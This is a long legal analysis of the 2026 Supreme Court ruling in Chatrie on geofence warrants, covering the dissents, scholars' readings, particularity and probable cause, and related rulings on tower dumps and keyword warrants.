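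Alito's best criticism is about which records the Fourth Amendment now protects. Card payments are about as hard to avoid as phones and can reveal the same clinic visits and political donations, yet under *Miller* the police can obtain bank records without a warrant. The majority did not really explain the difference. Commentators who welcomed the ruling made similar points. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* noted that the Court has never fully explained the difference, and Solove pointed out that bank accounts and telephone calls were also indispensable to daily life when the Court decided *Miller* and *Smith*.

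In a one-paragraph opinion, Barrett agreed with Alito that Chatrie could not reasonably expect privacy in these records, because they showed where he went in public and he had chosen to share them with Google. She did not share Alito's objections to *Carpenter* or to the Court's decision to take the case.

Alito, joined by Thomas, also complained that the ruling was advisory. By his count, a majority of the Fourth Circuit had already accepted that the police acted in good faith, and the Supreme Court had declined to review that point, so its ruling could not change Chatrie's conviction. The procedure was also obsolete, since Google could no longer answer such warrants. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor who filed a brief in the case, had made a similar point before the argument in *The Slowing of Fourth Amendment Law, and Now Advisory Opinions* (2026), where he called the coming decision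 in effect an advisory opinion.

Kagan answered that the appeals court was free to reconsider good faith in light of the ruling. She added that *Leon*, the case that created the exception, allows courts to settle the constitutional question first to guide the police. Tokson saw a catch-22 in Alito's position, because officers can nearly always claim they relied on a warrant in good faith when a legal question is new. If the Court declined every such case, it would never answer the question. Alito is probably right about Chatrie's prospects, though. Timothy Carpenter won in the Supreme Court in 2018 but, as Just Security noted, later lost on good-faith grounds.

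### What the Court left open

The holding covers historical phone location records that the government obtains from a company. In a footnote, the Court said it was not casting doubt on warrantless geofence searches in emergencies urgent enough to make them reasonable. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant met the probable cause and particularity requirements at each of the three steps. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that the warrant failed those requirements at steps two and three. The Fourth Circuit must also reconsider whether the good-faith exception applies.

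The immediate effect on police practice is fairly small, because officers were already getting warrants for this kind of data and Google had stopped being able to supply it. The ruling mainly stops police from demanding short periods of location data without a warrant, which the Fourth Circuit panel had allowed in 2024. It also gives police less guidance than *Carpenter* did. As Just Security put it, the Court in 2018 told the government to get a warrant and left no doubt that a properly drafted one would be enough. In *Chatrie*, the Court did not say whether any geofence warrant would be enough.

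### How far the reasoning reaches

Legal scholars disagree about how much the decision changes, largely because Kagan's reasoning is broader than the holding. The holding is about phone location, but her reasons for rejecting the third-party argument could apply to almost anything people do on a phone.

After the oral argument, Kerr thought that it had been, on the whole, a good morning for the government (Kerr, 2026, *A Few Thoughts on the Chatrie Oral Argument*). He later called the Court's opinion surprising and expansively pro-privacy (Stanford Law School, *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*). The home has traditionally had the strongest Fourth Amendment protection, but Kerr thought that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones.

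Tokson went further and called the Court's treatment of voluntary disclosure a "sea change". He argued on Dorf on Law that people who do something common will no longer count as having voluntarily exposed the resulting information, even if they could in theory have avoided doing it. He would apply this to much of what people do online, and even to walking along a pavement monitored by facial recognition cameras. The camera example goes well beyond what the majority needed to decide, since Kagan was writing about phones and stressed that their data can show where someone is inside a building.

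Solove reads the opinion almost as broadly but states his conclusions more cautiously. On TeachPrivacy, he drew from it several situations in which the third-party doctrine may no longer apply: the data amount to an exhaustive chronicle of someone's life, sharing them is an indispensable part of daily life, or the person regards the data as their own. He expects the doctrine to shrink until it rarely matters, without the Court ever overruling it. Whether he is right depends largely on whether any one of these conditions is enough. Kagan concluded that Location History met all of them, so a lower court could reasonably require all of them and leave much more data unprotected than Solove expects.

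Just Security took the opposite view, calling the decision "narrow and incremental" and Alito's warnings of upheaval overblown. On this reading, the Court mainly removed the seven-day question that *Carpenter* had left open and declined to treat opt-in services differently. That describes the holding accurately, but the Court also called *Carpenter* narrow, and eight years later it relied on *Carpenter* for nearly every step of its argument in *Chatrie*. Alito and Tokson, who disagree about almost everything else in the case, both expect later decisions to build on *Chatrie* in the same way.

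Tokson's one substantial objection to the majority is that he thinks Kagan went too far in suggesting that duration never matters. He agrees that it should not matter when police can look back through stored records. But an officer who photographs a house from the pavement is plainly not conducting a search, while a hidden camera that watches the same house for months perhaps should count as one. If courts have to ignore duration, they may treat the two alike and regulate neither.

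Others doubt that the courts should be the main safeguard. Before the ruling, Slobogin wrote in *Geofencing Case Shows Surveillance Tech Should Be Closely Tracked* that a revised version of Google's three-step process might be the best way to handle geofence requests, but that the public should not depend on private companies to act first in regulating the police. He wanted Congress and state legislatures to set rules for location tracking, facial recognition and licence-plate readers, including how long agencies may keep the data. Alito also thought that legislatures should take the lead, but he concluded that courts should hold back.

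Solove questioned how much protection a warrant gives. He quoted a study in which judges eventually approved 98 per cent of the warrant applications they reviewed, with a median review time of three minutes. The high approval rate may be partly due to police submitting good applications, but three minutes is not long to assess a procedure like the one in Midlothian, where the magistrate asked no questions. In the next edition of his casebook, Solove plans to ask whether some kinds of data should be off limits to the government even with a warrant.

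## Can a warrant that names no suspect be particular?

The Supreme Court (2026) sent the Midlothian case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the police had probable cause for the search and whether the warrant described the search narrowly enough at each of its three steps. Judges had been trying to answer both questions for several years. They disagree largely because they differ on what place the police searched.

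A warrant for a house identifies the place to be searched by its address, so officers search that house and leave the neighbours alone. A geofence warrant gives a circle on a map, but officers do not go there. Google goes through records on its servers and sends some of them to the police. If the place searched is the whole database, the warrant reaches hundreds of millions of people whom nobody suspects, and it is hard to see how better drafting could make it particular. If the place is only the rows that Google sends, a judge can limit the search by time and area.

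### The whole database

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took the database view in *United States v. Smith*, a case about the 2018 robbery of a postal driver in Mississippi. This is a different case from *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 ruling on dialled telephone numbers. Judge King (2024) wrote for a unanimous panel that geofence warrants are modern general warrants and therefore unconstitutional. Google had to search every Location History account to answer the warrant, and the police could not say whose account they wanted. PogoWasRight's *Federal Appeals Court Finds Geofence Warrants Are Categorically Unconstitutional* quotes the court's main objection, that these warrants "never include a specific user to be identified".

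On this reasoning, the size of the geofence makes no difference. A warrant covering a locked shed for five minutes fails for the same reason as the Albuquerque warrant that would have reached more than 3,000 people.

Orin Kerr urged the Supreme Court to reject the Fifth Circuit's approach. He compared Google's scan to trying a key in a lock. If a record does not match, the software moves on, and nobody learns anything about the phone's owner except that the phone was not in Midlothian. The Supreme Court has similarly treated a drug-sniffing dog that does not react. Kerr's comparison does not extend to the 19 people on the list, because the police did learn where their phones had been.

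He also argued that the amount of data a company has to scan depends on how it arranges its records. If Google had indexed Location History by place as well as by user, it could have gone straight to the Midlothian rows without scanning anyone else's, and the police would have received the same spreadsheet. Similarly, a hotel clerk whose card index is sorted by surname has to check every card to find out who stayed on 20 May, while a clerk whose register is sorted by date turns to one page. Few people would say that the police searched more guests at the first hotel. This is a serious difficulty for the database view, because the validity of a warrant would depend on something that makes no difference to the people in the records.

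The June decision also fits poorly with the Fifth Circuit's view, since the majority said the search happens when police obtain the data, and only Justice Gorsuch said it happens at the scan. But the Court left Chatrie's general-warrant argument open, so it did not overrule the Fifth Circuit on this point.

Judge King's objection rests on more than the scan. The general warrant of 1763 had two faults. The secretary of state had no evidence against any particular person, and the king's messengers decided whom to arrest. At the first step of a geofence warrant, officers decide very little, because Google returns every phone in the fence, whoever owns it. But they still have no evidence against any particular person on the list. Whether that invalidates the warrant is a question of probable cause, which the size of the database does not settle.

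### Only the rows that come back

Kerr thinks a geofence warrant can be particular if a judge limits it in time and physical space. He relies on two cases in which someone argued that a new kind of surveillance could not be described in a warrant. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), which concerned a hidden microphone, the Court struck down New York's eavesdropping law but indicated how a narrower one might work, with time limits and fresh probable cause for each renewal. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the government said it could not name the place a radio beeper would go, because the beeper's purpose was to find that out. The Court replied that a warrant could describe the object holding the beeper, the reasons for installing it and how long the tracking would last.

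The Supreme Court cited these pages of Kerr's brief in June, when it said that particularity has to take account of the technology the police use. Though only a citation, this suggests that the majority did not consider a valid geofence warrant impossible.

Kerr thought step one in Midlothian met his test, because a robber has to arrive and leave, accomplices may wait nearby in a car, and an hour and 150 metres seemed a reasonable allowance for this. But how much a limit on area narrows a search depends on what is inside it, and Kerr described the area as rural. Lauck, who had heard the evidence, called it a busy part of the Richmond metropolitan area, and the largest error circle included a hotel, a restaurant and apartments.

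In *Berger* and *Karo*, unlike in a geofence case, the police also began with a suspect, which Kerr tends to pass over. The microphone in *Berger* was in the office of a man under investigation for bribery, and the beeper in *Karo* was in a can of ether that agents believed the buyers would use to extract cocaine. The cases show that a warrant can be particular without naming every place that surveillance will reach, but not that it can be particular without suspicion of anyone.

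A search limited by time and area can also be large. The Albuquerque warrant had both limits, and one of its areas included a mosque during funerals. So the view that the police search only the records returned seems more workable than the view that they search the whole database, but it leaves most of the decision to the judge who reviews the map.

### Probable cause for whom?

The government says it needed probable cause to believe that Google held information that would help solve the robbery. Its best precedent is *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978). Police suspected nobody at the student newspaper, but they wanted to identify protesters who had attacked officers at a demonstration, and the newspaper might have photographed them. The Supreme Court allowed the search, saying that what matters is reason to believe that the things sought are in the place to be searched. The definition of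 probable cause that the Court repeated in June comes partly from this case, and it does not require police to suspect the person whose property they search.

Lauck required much more. Under Fourth Circuit precedent, police who want to search everyone on a premises need good reason to believe that anyone present is probably taking part in the crime. She applied this rule to the geofence and found no such reason for each of the 19 users. She accepted that there may have been a fair probability that the warrant would produce the robber's location, so she disagreed with the government mainly about how many people the probable cause had to cover. Judge Wynn of the Fourth Circuit also concluded that the warrant lacked probable cause, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, made a similar argument in a brief to the Supreme Court (CDT 2026).

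Much of this argument is about *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979). Police had a warrant to search a tavern in Aurora, Illinois, and its bartender for heroin. They also searched the customers and found heroin in a cigarette packet carried by one of them, Ventura Ybarra. The Supreme Court held that the warrant did not cover him. Being near people suspected of a crime, which the Court called "mere propinquity," does not by itself give police probable cause to search someone.

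Chatrie's side compares the geofence to the tavern in *Ybarra* and the 19 users to its customers, arguing that the police searched each user because they happened to be near a robbery. Kerr thinks *Ybarra* helps the government. In his account, the case sets a special rule for physical searches of people, and the police in Midlothian did not physically search anyone. He sees learning which phones were in the geofence as like walking into the tavern and seeing who is there, which the tavern warrant allowed.

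The June ruling weakens Kerr's comparison. Anyone in a bar can see the other customers, but the Court has now held that people keep a privacy interest in their own location records, even for a short period. Getting those records therefore invades each user's own privacy, as searching a pocket does. Kerr's comparison still has some force at step one, where the police saw about 11 points per person inside one circle, but much less at step two. The warrant for the bar would not have justified following nine customers out and noting that one went to a hospital and another to a school.

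Lauck's test may also be too strict, because it treats searching a record like searching a person. Under *Zurcher*, police can search the property of people who did nothing wrong if the property probably holds evidence. A bystander's location record might be evidence if the bystander saw the robbery. A milder test would require reason to think that each user on the list was either involved or a witness. Lauck considered witnesses and noted that police had already interviewed some of them. She found nothing in the application to suggest that even a substantial number of the people in the fence had taken part in the crime or seen it. The search of a user like Mr Blue, who may only have driven past, would fail the milder test too.

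Sometimes a person's presence in a place is good evidence against them. The government cited a Fourth Circuit case, *United States v. McLamb* (2018), which upheld a warrant to identify anyone who logged in to a hidden website for sharing images of child abuse. Lauck replied that people who used that site were probably committing the crime by doing so, whereas being a customer of a credit union does not suggest that someone robbed it. The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), holding that police could arrest all three men in a car that contained cocaine because it was reasonable to infer that they were involved together. Both rulings still require suspicion of each person, but they accept that the character of a place, or the small number of people in it, can justify suspecting everyone there.

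Kerr wrote in *The Fourth Amendment and Geofence Warrants* (2022) that Lauck's reasoning had "some major problems". He has since pointed to a different weakness in the government's case that Chatrie did not raise. If few offenders had switched on Location History, a geofence warrant was unlikely to find anyone, and a court could have held that there was no probable cause. The magistrate in Midlothian had no information about how often Google's data identified a robber.

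### Who decides after the first list?

Whether or not the warrant was particular at step one, it gave police much more freedom when they asked for the extra hour of data at step two and the names at step three. It said only that they would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew of the crime.

Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought this clearly inadequate, because the warrant mentioned an attempt to narrow the list but did not require it, and gave no criteria for choosing between phones. The police could therefore collect more sensitive information without persuading a magistrate that it would reveal anything about the robbery. She pointed out that nothing in the warrant prevented Hylton's first request, for everything on all 19 devices, and thought even the later list of nine may have been too long. She also quoted the warning against a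 "roving commission" in *Berger*, the case Kerr uses to show that such warrants can work. Jackson wrote that the warrant failed at steps two and three "at a minimum", so she did not endorse step one either.

The government answers that officers always use judgment in carrying out a warrant and that Hylton's choices were reasonable. Officers searching a house do decide which drawer to open first. But in Midlothian, Hylton chose whose records to open, which is closer to deciding which house to enter.

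Lauck had reached the same conclusion as Jackson about the later steps, and she noticed a tension in the government's position. The government told her that the police had probable cause for all the data on everyone, including names, without any narrowing. If so, steps two and three were not required. Otherwise, the police needed a new justification to go further, and no judge ever looked for one.

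Venable's *Fourth Circuit Dodges Constitutionality of Geofence Warrants* (2025) reports that in the Fourth Circuit's 2025 ruling, Judge Berner saw no Fourth Amendment search in step one but would have required a warrant for steps two and three. Kerr, by contrast, said that if there was a search, it happened when police obtained the location records at steps one and two, and that the names and other account details at step three have no constitutional protection. He also argued that anonymity should not matter, because police can easily link an account to a name. The June decision makes Berner's view of step one hard to maintain, because police accessed users' location data at that step.

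Kerr doubts that the Fourth Amendment permits a warrant in several stages. Magistrates decide whether a search may happen, and officers normally decide how to carry it out. By signing these applications, magistrates turned Google's three-step policy into court orders. He would prefer a single request for everything inside the fence, with rules that stop police from using data about people who turn out to be irrelevant. He was also unsure about step two, because an extra hour seemed a small expansion to him, but a search that started in one circle and then followed phones anywhere might be a large one.

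His objection and Jackson's seem to lead to the same practical solution. Police could get one warrant for the anonymised list, study it, and then apply for a second that identifies particular devices by number, explaining why each one matters. Both would be ordinary warrants, and a judge would check the reasons for each. *Berger* similarly required police to have fresh probable cause to extend a bugging order. The second application would take time, but it would not have been the main delay in Midlothian, where Hylton waited eight days for the first list and spent another eleven arguing over the second.

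### Applications that magistrates granted and refused

Federal magistrate judges faced these questions before the appeals courts did, and a few of them wrote opinions in 2020 and 2021. Those opinions do not show how magistrates usually ruled, because most magistrates who signed geofence warrants, like the one in Midlothian, published no reasons. Google received 11,554 geofence warrants in 2020.

In Chicago in 2020, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes refused a warrant in an investigation of stolen prescription drugs. The government wanted three 45-minute geofences, two of them around the same place at different times. As Lauck recounts, Fuentes found no reason to think that anyone entering those places, apart from the unknown suspect, was involved in the crime. He relied on *Ybarra* and objected that the government could get the identifiers of anyone who passed through, or who only appeared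 to because of the margin of error in the location data.

Two months later, in the same court, Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani granted a warrant for location data from around the sites of a series of suspected arsons. The fences covered commercial lots and nearby roads for short periods in the early morning, and the government drew them to exclude homes as far as possible. Few people would have been there at that hour without some connection to the fires.

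In June 2021, a Kansas magistrate judge, Angel Mitchell, refused an application for an hour of location data around a building where the government believed someone had committed a crime. She did so partly because the government gave little reason to think that the offender had a phone there or that Google would have its location. She therefore doubted the link between the crime and Google's database, which the government's own test requires. The fence also covered public streets and another business, and she doubted that there was cause to search bystanders.

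In December 2021, Magistrate Judge Michael Harvey granted a warrant in Washington, DC. It covered just over three hours in total, in short periods on several days, and video appeared to show the suspects using phones. Harvey accepted that the data might include some uninvolved people. But the government had to return to him so that a judge would approve the choice of devices before Google identified anyone.

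Fuentes read *Ybarra* as requiring much more than Harvey did, but the facts also explain a good part of the difference in outcome between these decisions. The government did better when few strangers were likely to be around, when it had evidence that the offender was using a phone, and when a judge kept control over the names. The Midlothian warrant met only the second of these conditions. State judges have also refused applications. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2025) describes a 2022 decision in which Judge David Oblon of Fairfax County, Virginia, turned down a warrant in a motel shooting case because of privacy concerns and because he thought it might be too broad.

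### Three invented warrants

The competing tests are easier to compare on the same facts. Suppose that police want data for each of these crimes.

- Thieves break into a warehouse on an industrial estate at 3 a.m. The police ask for 25 minutes of data from the empty yard, which is 60 metres from the nearest road. No camera shows the thieves.
- Someone shoots a man in the stairwell of a block of 120 flats at 8 p.m. A camera shows the gunman holding a phone. The police ask for an hour of data from the whole building.
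- Someone at a political rally of 5,000 people throws a petrol bomb at a police car after speaking on a phone. The police ask for two hours of data from the square.

| Test | Warehouse yard | Flats | Rally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit: the search covers the whole database | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Government: cause to believe Google holds useful evidence | Uncertain | Passes | Passes |
| Lauck: cause for every user in the fence | Probably passes | Fails | Fails |
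| Kerr: reasonable limits on time and area | Passes | Arguable | Probably too broad as drafted |

The government's test depends on how likely the offender is to be in the data, not on who else is there. The least intrusive warrant is the hardest to justify under that test because nobody saw the warehouse thieves with a phone. A judge could probably still infer that people who plan a burglary together carry phones, but Mitchell refused the Kansas application partly because it left a similar gap.

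At the warehouse, almost anyone in the yard at that hour is a suspect or a possible witness, so Lauck's test and Kerr's give the same result. The list might also include a security guard or someone sleeping rough, and the police would have reason to speak to them. The main risk is Google's margin of error. A phone on the road could appear in the yard if its confidence radius were 100 metres, and a carefully drafted warrant would exclude points with a radius that large.

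The block of flats shows why area alone is a poor measure. If the building covers 1,500 square metres, the fence is only about 2 per cent of the size of the Midlothian circle, yet most of the phones inside belong to people who are at home, where their presence needs no explanation and where the Fourth Amendment has traditionally protected people most. Kerr could reply that the *Karo* warrant allowed tracking inside private places, but that beeper was in a container that agents had already linked to a drug crime. The police could write a much better warrant by asking for ten minutes of data instead of an hour, and only for phones that arrived shortly before the shooting and left straight after it. Most residents would not appear on that list, and the warrant would contain the kind of criterion that Jackson looked for and did not find in Midlothian.

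The rally is the hardest of the three because attendance is the sensitive fact. Police can use a list of phones from the warehouse to investigate a burglary, but from a list made at the rally they would also learn who supports a cause. In *Zurcher* the Court said that judges must apply the warrant rules with "scrupulous exactitude" when a search could affect First Amendment freedoms such as speech. A judge could limit the search to one corner of the square and five minutes, but it might still return hundreds of people, since crowds gather around a burning car. Almost all of them would be witnesses, so the search might satisfy the milder version of Lauck's test, but looking for witnesses would not obviously justify following everyone's phone home at step two.

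A warrant can meet the probable cause requirement even when it covers a crowd. In *United States v. Rhine* (2023), a federal judge in Washington upheld the geofence warrant for the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021. The building was closed to the public, so most people inside were either breaking the law or able to witness others doing it. The number of people a warrant covers therefore seems to matter less than whether they had an innocent reason to be there.

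### The courts since June 2026

On 30 June, the day after *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court granted two other petitions about geofence warrants, set aside the lower courts' rulings and sent the cases back. In *Wells v. Texas* (2026), it told the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, to reconsider Aaron Wells's case in light of *Chatrie*. The other ruling came from the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026). Such orders require the lower courts to look again now that the law has changed, but do not mean that they reached the wrong result.

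Federal courts in Texas have to follow the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Smith*, which treats geofence warrants as general warrants. Texas state courts do not have to follow the Fifth Circuit on constitutional questions and could uphold a well-drafted warrant. The same evidence might then be lawful in a state prosecution and unlawful in a federal one in the same city, until the Supreme Court settled the question.

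The Fourth Circuit has taken up Chatrie's case again. A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors urged it to hold that the warrant was too broad, as Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reported. The court had scheduled argument by 20 October, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

The judges' existing views on the warrant somewhat favour Chatrie, since most of the seven who found a search in 2025 also thought the warrant was defective. The seven who found no search will now have to consider the warrant for the first time, unless the court decides the case on good faith.

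### Why the evidence has usually stayed in

The trial court relied on the good-faith exception to deny Chatrie's motion to suppress. The same exception allowed the evidence in *Smith*, even though the Fifth Circuit called geofence warrants unconstitutional. Courts exclude evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and the Supreme Court reasoned in *Leon* that there is little to deter when an officer gets a warrant and the mistake is the magistrate's. The exception does not apply if the officer misled the magistrate, if the magistrate rubber-stamped the application, or if the warrant was so plainly defective that no reasonable officer would have trusted it.

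Novelty therefore helps the police. According to PogoWasRight, the Fifth Circuit accepted that officers in 2018 could rely on a geofence warrant because the technology was new and they had asked more experienced agencies for guidance. Lauck made a similar point about Hylton, who had consulted prosecutors. An officer who consults others and follows the usual procedure will nearly always look reasonable, even if that procedure turns out to be unconstitutional.

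It also lets judges avoid the question entirely. In the Fourth Circuit's 2025 ruling, Chief Judge Diaz wrote that the exception applied and that the court should therefore not reach the merits, according to *The Fourth Circuit’s Geofencing Case Ends Not With a Bang*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Venable describes a similar opinion by Judge Heytens, joined by Judges Harris and Berner, who thought Lauck was right to admit the evidence however the questions about the search and the warrant were answered. Of the 15 judges, only Judge Gregory would have ruled for Chatrie. This restraint is reasonable, since a court need not decide a constitutional question that cannot change the result. But it left police in Virginia with no binding answer on what a geofence warrant had to contain, nine years after Google's first one.

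The good-faith exception ought to shrink as courts reach decisions. Lauck warned that it might not save the next warrant and that her court would not "simply rubber-stamp" applications. An officer in Mississippi who obtained a geofence warrant after the Fifth Circuit's August 2024 ruling would struggle to say that the law was unclear. Few such cases are likely, though, because Google finished moving Location History off its servers in July 2025. Most of the cases still before the courts presumably involve warrants from the years when the law was unsettled, and the exception protects those warrants best.

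## Which rules cover tower dumps, keyword searches and purchased data?

Google can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History, but police can still run reverse searches on phone carriers' records, search engine queries, and location data sold by brokers. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these searches. The rules for tower dumps and keyword warrants depend on which court hears the case, and agencies generally buy location data without going to court.

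### Tower dumps

Phone carriers make a time-stamped record each time a phone connects to one of their cell sites, and keep these records for their own purposes, such as finding weak spots in the network. In a tower dump, a carrier gives police the identifiers of every phone that connected to a given tower during a set period. The method is most useful when police think the same people committed several crimes, because they can look for phones that appear on the lists for more than one scene.

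Tower dumps give coarse locations. The records in *Carpenter* placed a phone only within a sector, and the sectors ranged from more than four times to nearly 150 times the area of the Midlothian geofence. A tower dump therefore usually reveals less about each person than a geofence warrant did, but it can cover many more people.

*Carpenter* left open whether a tower dump is a search, but since June the government has had a harder time arguing that it is not. A tower dump consists of cell-site records, which *Carpenter* protected, and the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that a short time period makes no difference. The government can still argue that one connection to one antenna reveals almost nothing about where someone was, though Kagan rejected a similar argument about two hours of data.

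### The Mississippi applications

The most sweeping ruling on tower dumps came from an investigation around Jackson, Mississippi. In February 2025, Magistrate Judge Andrew Harris refused the FBI's request for warrants for data from four carriers. According to Court Watch's *Judge Rules Tower Dumps Unconstitutional*, agents were investigating 14 months of killings, shootings and car thefts that they blamed on a local gang. They asked for data from towers serving nine crime scenes, for between ten minutes and an hour at each. Resch reports that the agents had seven possible suspects but had not shown probable cause that any particular suspect had committed any particular crime. They also conceded that the data would include innocent people.

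Mississippi is in the Fifth Circuit, so Harris had to follow *Smith*, which treats geofence warrants as general warrants. He thought the tower dumps were worse in one respect, because the geofence in *Smith* had caught only three devices in a rural county, whereas the dumps could cover thousands of people in cities and suburbs (quoted in *S.D.Miss.: Because CA5 prohibits broad geofence warrants, cell tower dump warrant unreasonable*, a post on a Fourth Amendment law blog).

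In June 2025 the government made a new, much narrower request. It covered six locations over two days, with 10 to 30 minutes of records for each, and asked only for phones that had connected to at least two of the towers. That last condition can greatly reduce the number of phones returned. Suppose, for illustration, that a carrier has 600,000 phones in a city, and 3,000 of them, or one in 200, connect to a given tower in half an hour. If people moved around independently of one another, only about 15 of them would also appear on an equally long list from a second tower. The real number would be higher, because some people live near one tower and work near the other, but still a small fraction of the 6,000 entries on the two full lists.

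Harris refused again, and the government asked District Judge Carlton Reeves to review the refusals. On 5 August 2026 Reeves upheld them and held that no tower dump warrant can satisfy the Fourth Amendment. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) sets out his reasoning. He drew on *Carpenter*, *Smith* and *Chatrie* to find that a tower dump is a search. The government argued that *Smith* protects only more precise data and that a tower dump resembles a security camera. Reeves replied that the technique harms privacy whatever its precision, and that cameras film people in public while tower records can identify people inside buildings. He found that the warrants were general warrants because they named no particular user. He also found that the government lacked probable cause for each phone on the lists, noting that some of the areas included major highways at rush hour.

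Reeves accepted that tower dumps are "uniquely effective" for linked crimes and that his ruling might thwart some investigations. But he did not think the June limits helped, because the carriers would still have to go through all their records to find the phones that appeared twice. He wrote that "post facto narrowing" could not justify the search.

This is the weakest part of the ruling. It depends on the Fifth Circuit's whole-database view, which fits poorly with *Chatrie*. If the search happens only when police obtain the data, the June request would have invaded the privacy only of people whose phones were near two of the crime scenes at the relevant times. It is also unclear how much the carriers would have to scan. If a carrier can look up records by tower, as Google's lawyers suggested in Chatrie's case, it would only have to compare six short lists.

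The Justice Department appealed in September, although Arnold & Porter saw no clear route for an appeal because there was no defendant and no obvious final order. On 30 November, the day its brief was due, the department asked the Fifth Circuit to dismiss the appeal, saying only that it "has determined not to proceed", according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ abruptly waves white flag on mass spying tool* (2026). Reeves's ruling therefore stands, though it binds no other judge, even in his own district. Dropping the appeal also avoided the risk of a Fifth Circuit decision that would have bound federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but the government has not said whether that was its reason.

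*Chatrie* supports Reeves's finding in the August ruling that a tower dump is a search, but his conclusion that no warrant could ever authorise one comes from *Smith*. Court Watch's *Judge Rules Tower Dumps Search Inherently Unconstitutional* presents the ruling as an early consequence of *Chatrie*, which it says "struck down" geofence searches, but the Supreme Court did not go that far.

### Tower dumps in other courts

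Trial judges elsewhere disagree about whether a tower dump is a search, and those who think it is disagree about whether a warrant for one can be valid.

In Nevada, police investigating a double murder got a warrant for records from cell towers near the two places where the victims' bodies and vehicle were found. One carrier returned records on 1,686 people. In *United States v. Spurlock* (2025), the federal judge followed the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Smith*, which does not bind courts in Nevada, and called the warrant an impermissible general warrant. The judge declined to suppress the evidence, mainly because of the good-faith exception.

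In *State v. Bryant* (December 2025), a New Jersey appeals court considered four much broader warrants, issued after a home-invasion robbery and sexual assault. They covered more than 20 towers across about 193 square miles and called for social security numbers and dates of birth. The state received information on 10,477 phone users and did not dispute that all but three had nothing to do with the crime. The court held the warrants unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because police would have identified the defendants by other means. It also ordered the state to delete the data on everyone else once the criminal case no longer needed it. Few courts have done anything for the bystanders in these searches, who normally never learn that police had their records.

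In 2023, a magistrate judge in Chicago approved a tower dump in an investigation of five linked attacks in a sex-trafficking case. The government agreed to use only the numbers that appeared at two or more scenes and not to pursue the rest, for example by getting subscribers' names. An employee outside the investigation had to keep the remaining data, which investigators could not see without another court order. The judge admitted that the conditions were "not bullet-proof", since an innocent person might pass two of the scenes.

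The Chicago warrant's main safeguard closely resembles the one in the June 2025 Mississippi application. The Mississippi request was arguably less intrusive, because it asked only for the phones that overlapped, while in Chicago a government employee would hold everyone's data. The judges reached opposite results mainly because only one of them was bound by *Smith*. In *United States v. James* (2021), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, Missouri and five neighbouring states, also accepted a showing of probable cause like the one in Mississippi. Evidence that an offender probably carried a phone, and that the carrier's records would probably help identify him, can therefore be enough for a warrant in Minnesota but not in Mississippi.

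### Keyword warrants

For a keyword warrant, police typically choose words that the offender probably needed to look up, such as the victim's address. The search company may first return IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, which police can then trace to a subscriber.

The Colorado Supreme Court was the first state supreme court to rule on a keyword warrant, in *People v. Seymour* (2023). After a fatal arson in Denver, investigators suspected that the arsonist had looked up the address beforehand. They obtained warrants ordering Google to identify everyone who had searched for it in the two weeks before the fire. Google followed a staged process similar to the one for geofences and produced five IP addresses in Colorado, one of which led to Seymour.

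The court held that Seymour had a privacy interest in his search history under the Colorado constitution. It also recognised that such a warrant affects freedom of expression, since people's searches show what they read and think about, and it required judges to apply the constitutional rules with "scrupulous exactitude". It found the warrant sufficiently particular. It assumed, without deciding, that the warrant lacked probable cause for each individual, and admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The court said its ruling "neither condones nor condemns" such warrants in future.

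In Pennsylvania, police investigating the sexual assault of a woman identified as K.M. thought her attacker had probably searched for her name or address first. They got a warrant for the IP address of anyone who had done so shortly before the crime. The state supreme court upheld the use of the evidence in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* on 16 December 2025 (Kerr, 2025).

Only three of the seven justices decided that people have no expectation of privacy in ordinary search records. They distinguished *Carpenter* by reasoning that phone users cannot avoid leaving a trail of location data, whereas people searching the internet can choose methods that leave fewer records. Chief Justice Todd, joined by Justices Mundy and McCaffery, would have upheld the warrant simply because police had probable cause for it. Mundy added that she would agree with the other three if she had to decide the privacy question.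 So a majority of the court leaned against protection, but no majority ruling binds lower courts on the point.

*Chatrie* makes the reasoning of those three justices hard to defend under the federal Constitution. Kagan rejected much the same argument about Location History, even though users could leave it off, and looking something up is one of the most ordinary things people do on a phone. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites *Kurtz* as a sign of how aggressively some courts were still applying the third-party doctrine to digital data.

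There is still a reasonable argument that search history is unprotected. The Court said that phone users do not share their location in the normal sense of wanting a company to see or use it, but somebody who types a question into Google does want Google to use it to give them an answer. Justice Alito asked in his dissent whether search history remains unprotected, and the decision does not settle that. The best reply is probably that people also want Google to use their location, to show them traffic on the way home, and that did not defeat Chatrie's claim. According to Resch, the government also conceded at oral argument that obtaining someone's emails, photographs or calendar entries from Google would be a Fourth Amendment search. It would be odd to protect a note about an illness in a Google calendar more than a Google search for its symptoms.

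If searches have federal protection, the police will need to show probable cause, which may be easier than for a geofence. Anyone can drive past a credit union, but few strangers have a reason to look up a particular house in the two weeks before an arson there. A friend, a courier or an estate agent might, so the results will usually include some innocent people whom the police have to rule out. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would presumably still invalidate all keyword warrants if Google has to go through every user's searches to answer one.

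### Warrants for chatbot prompts

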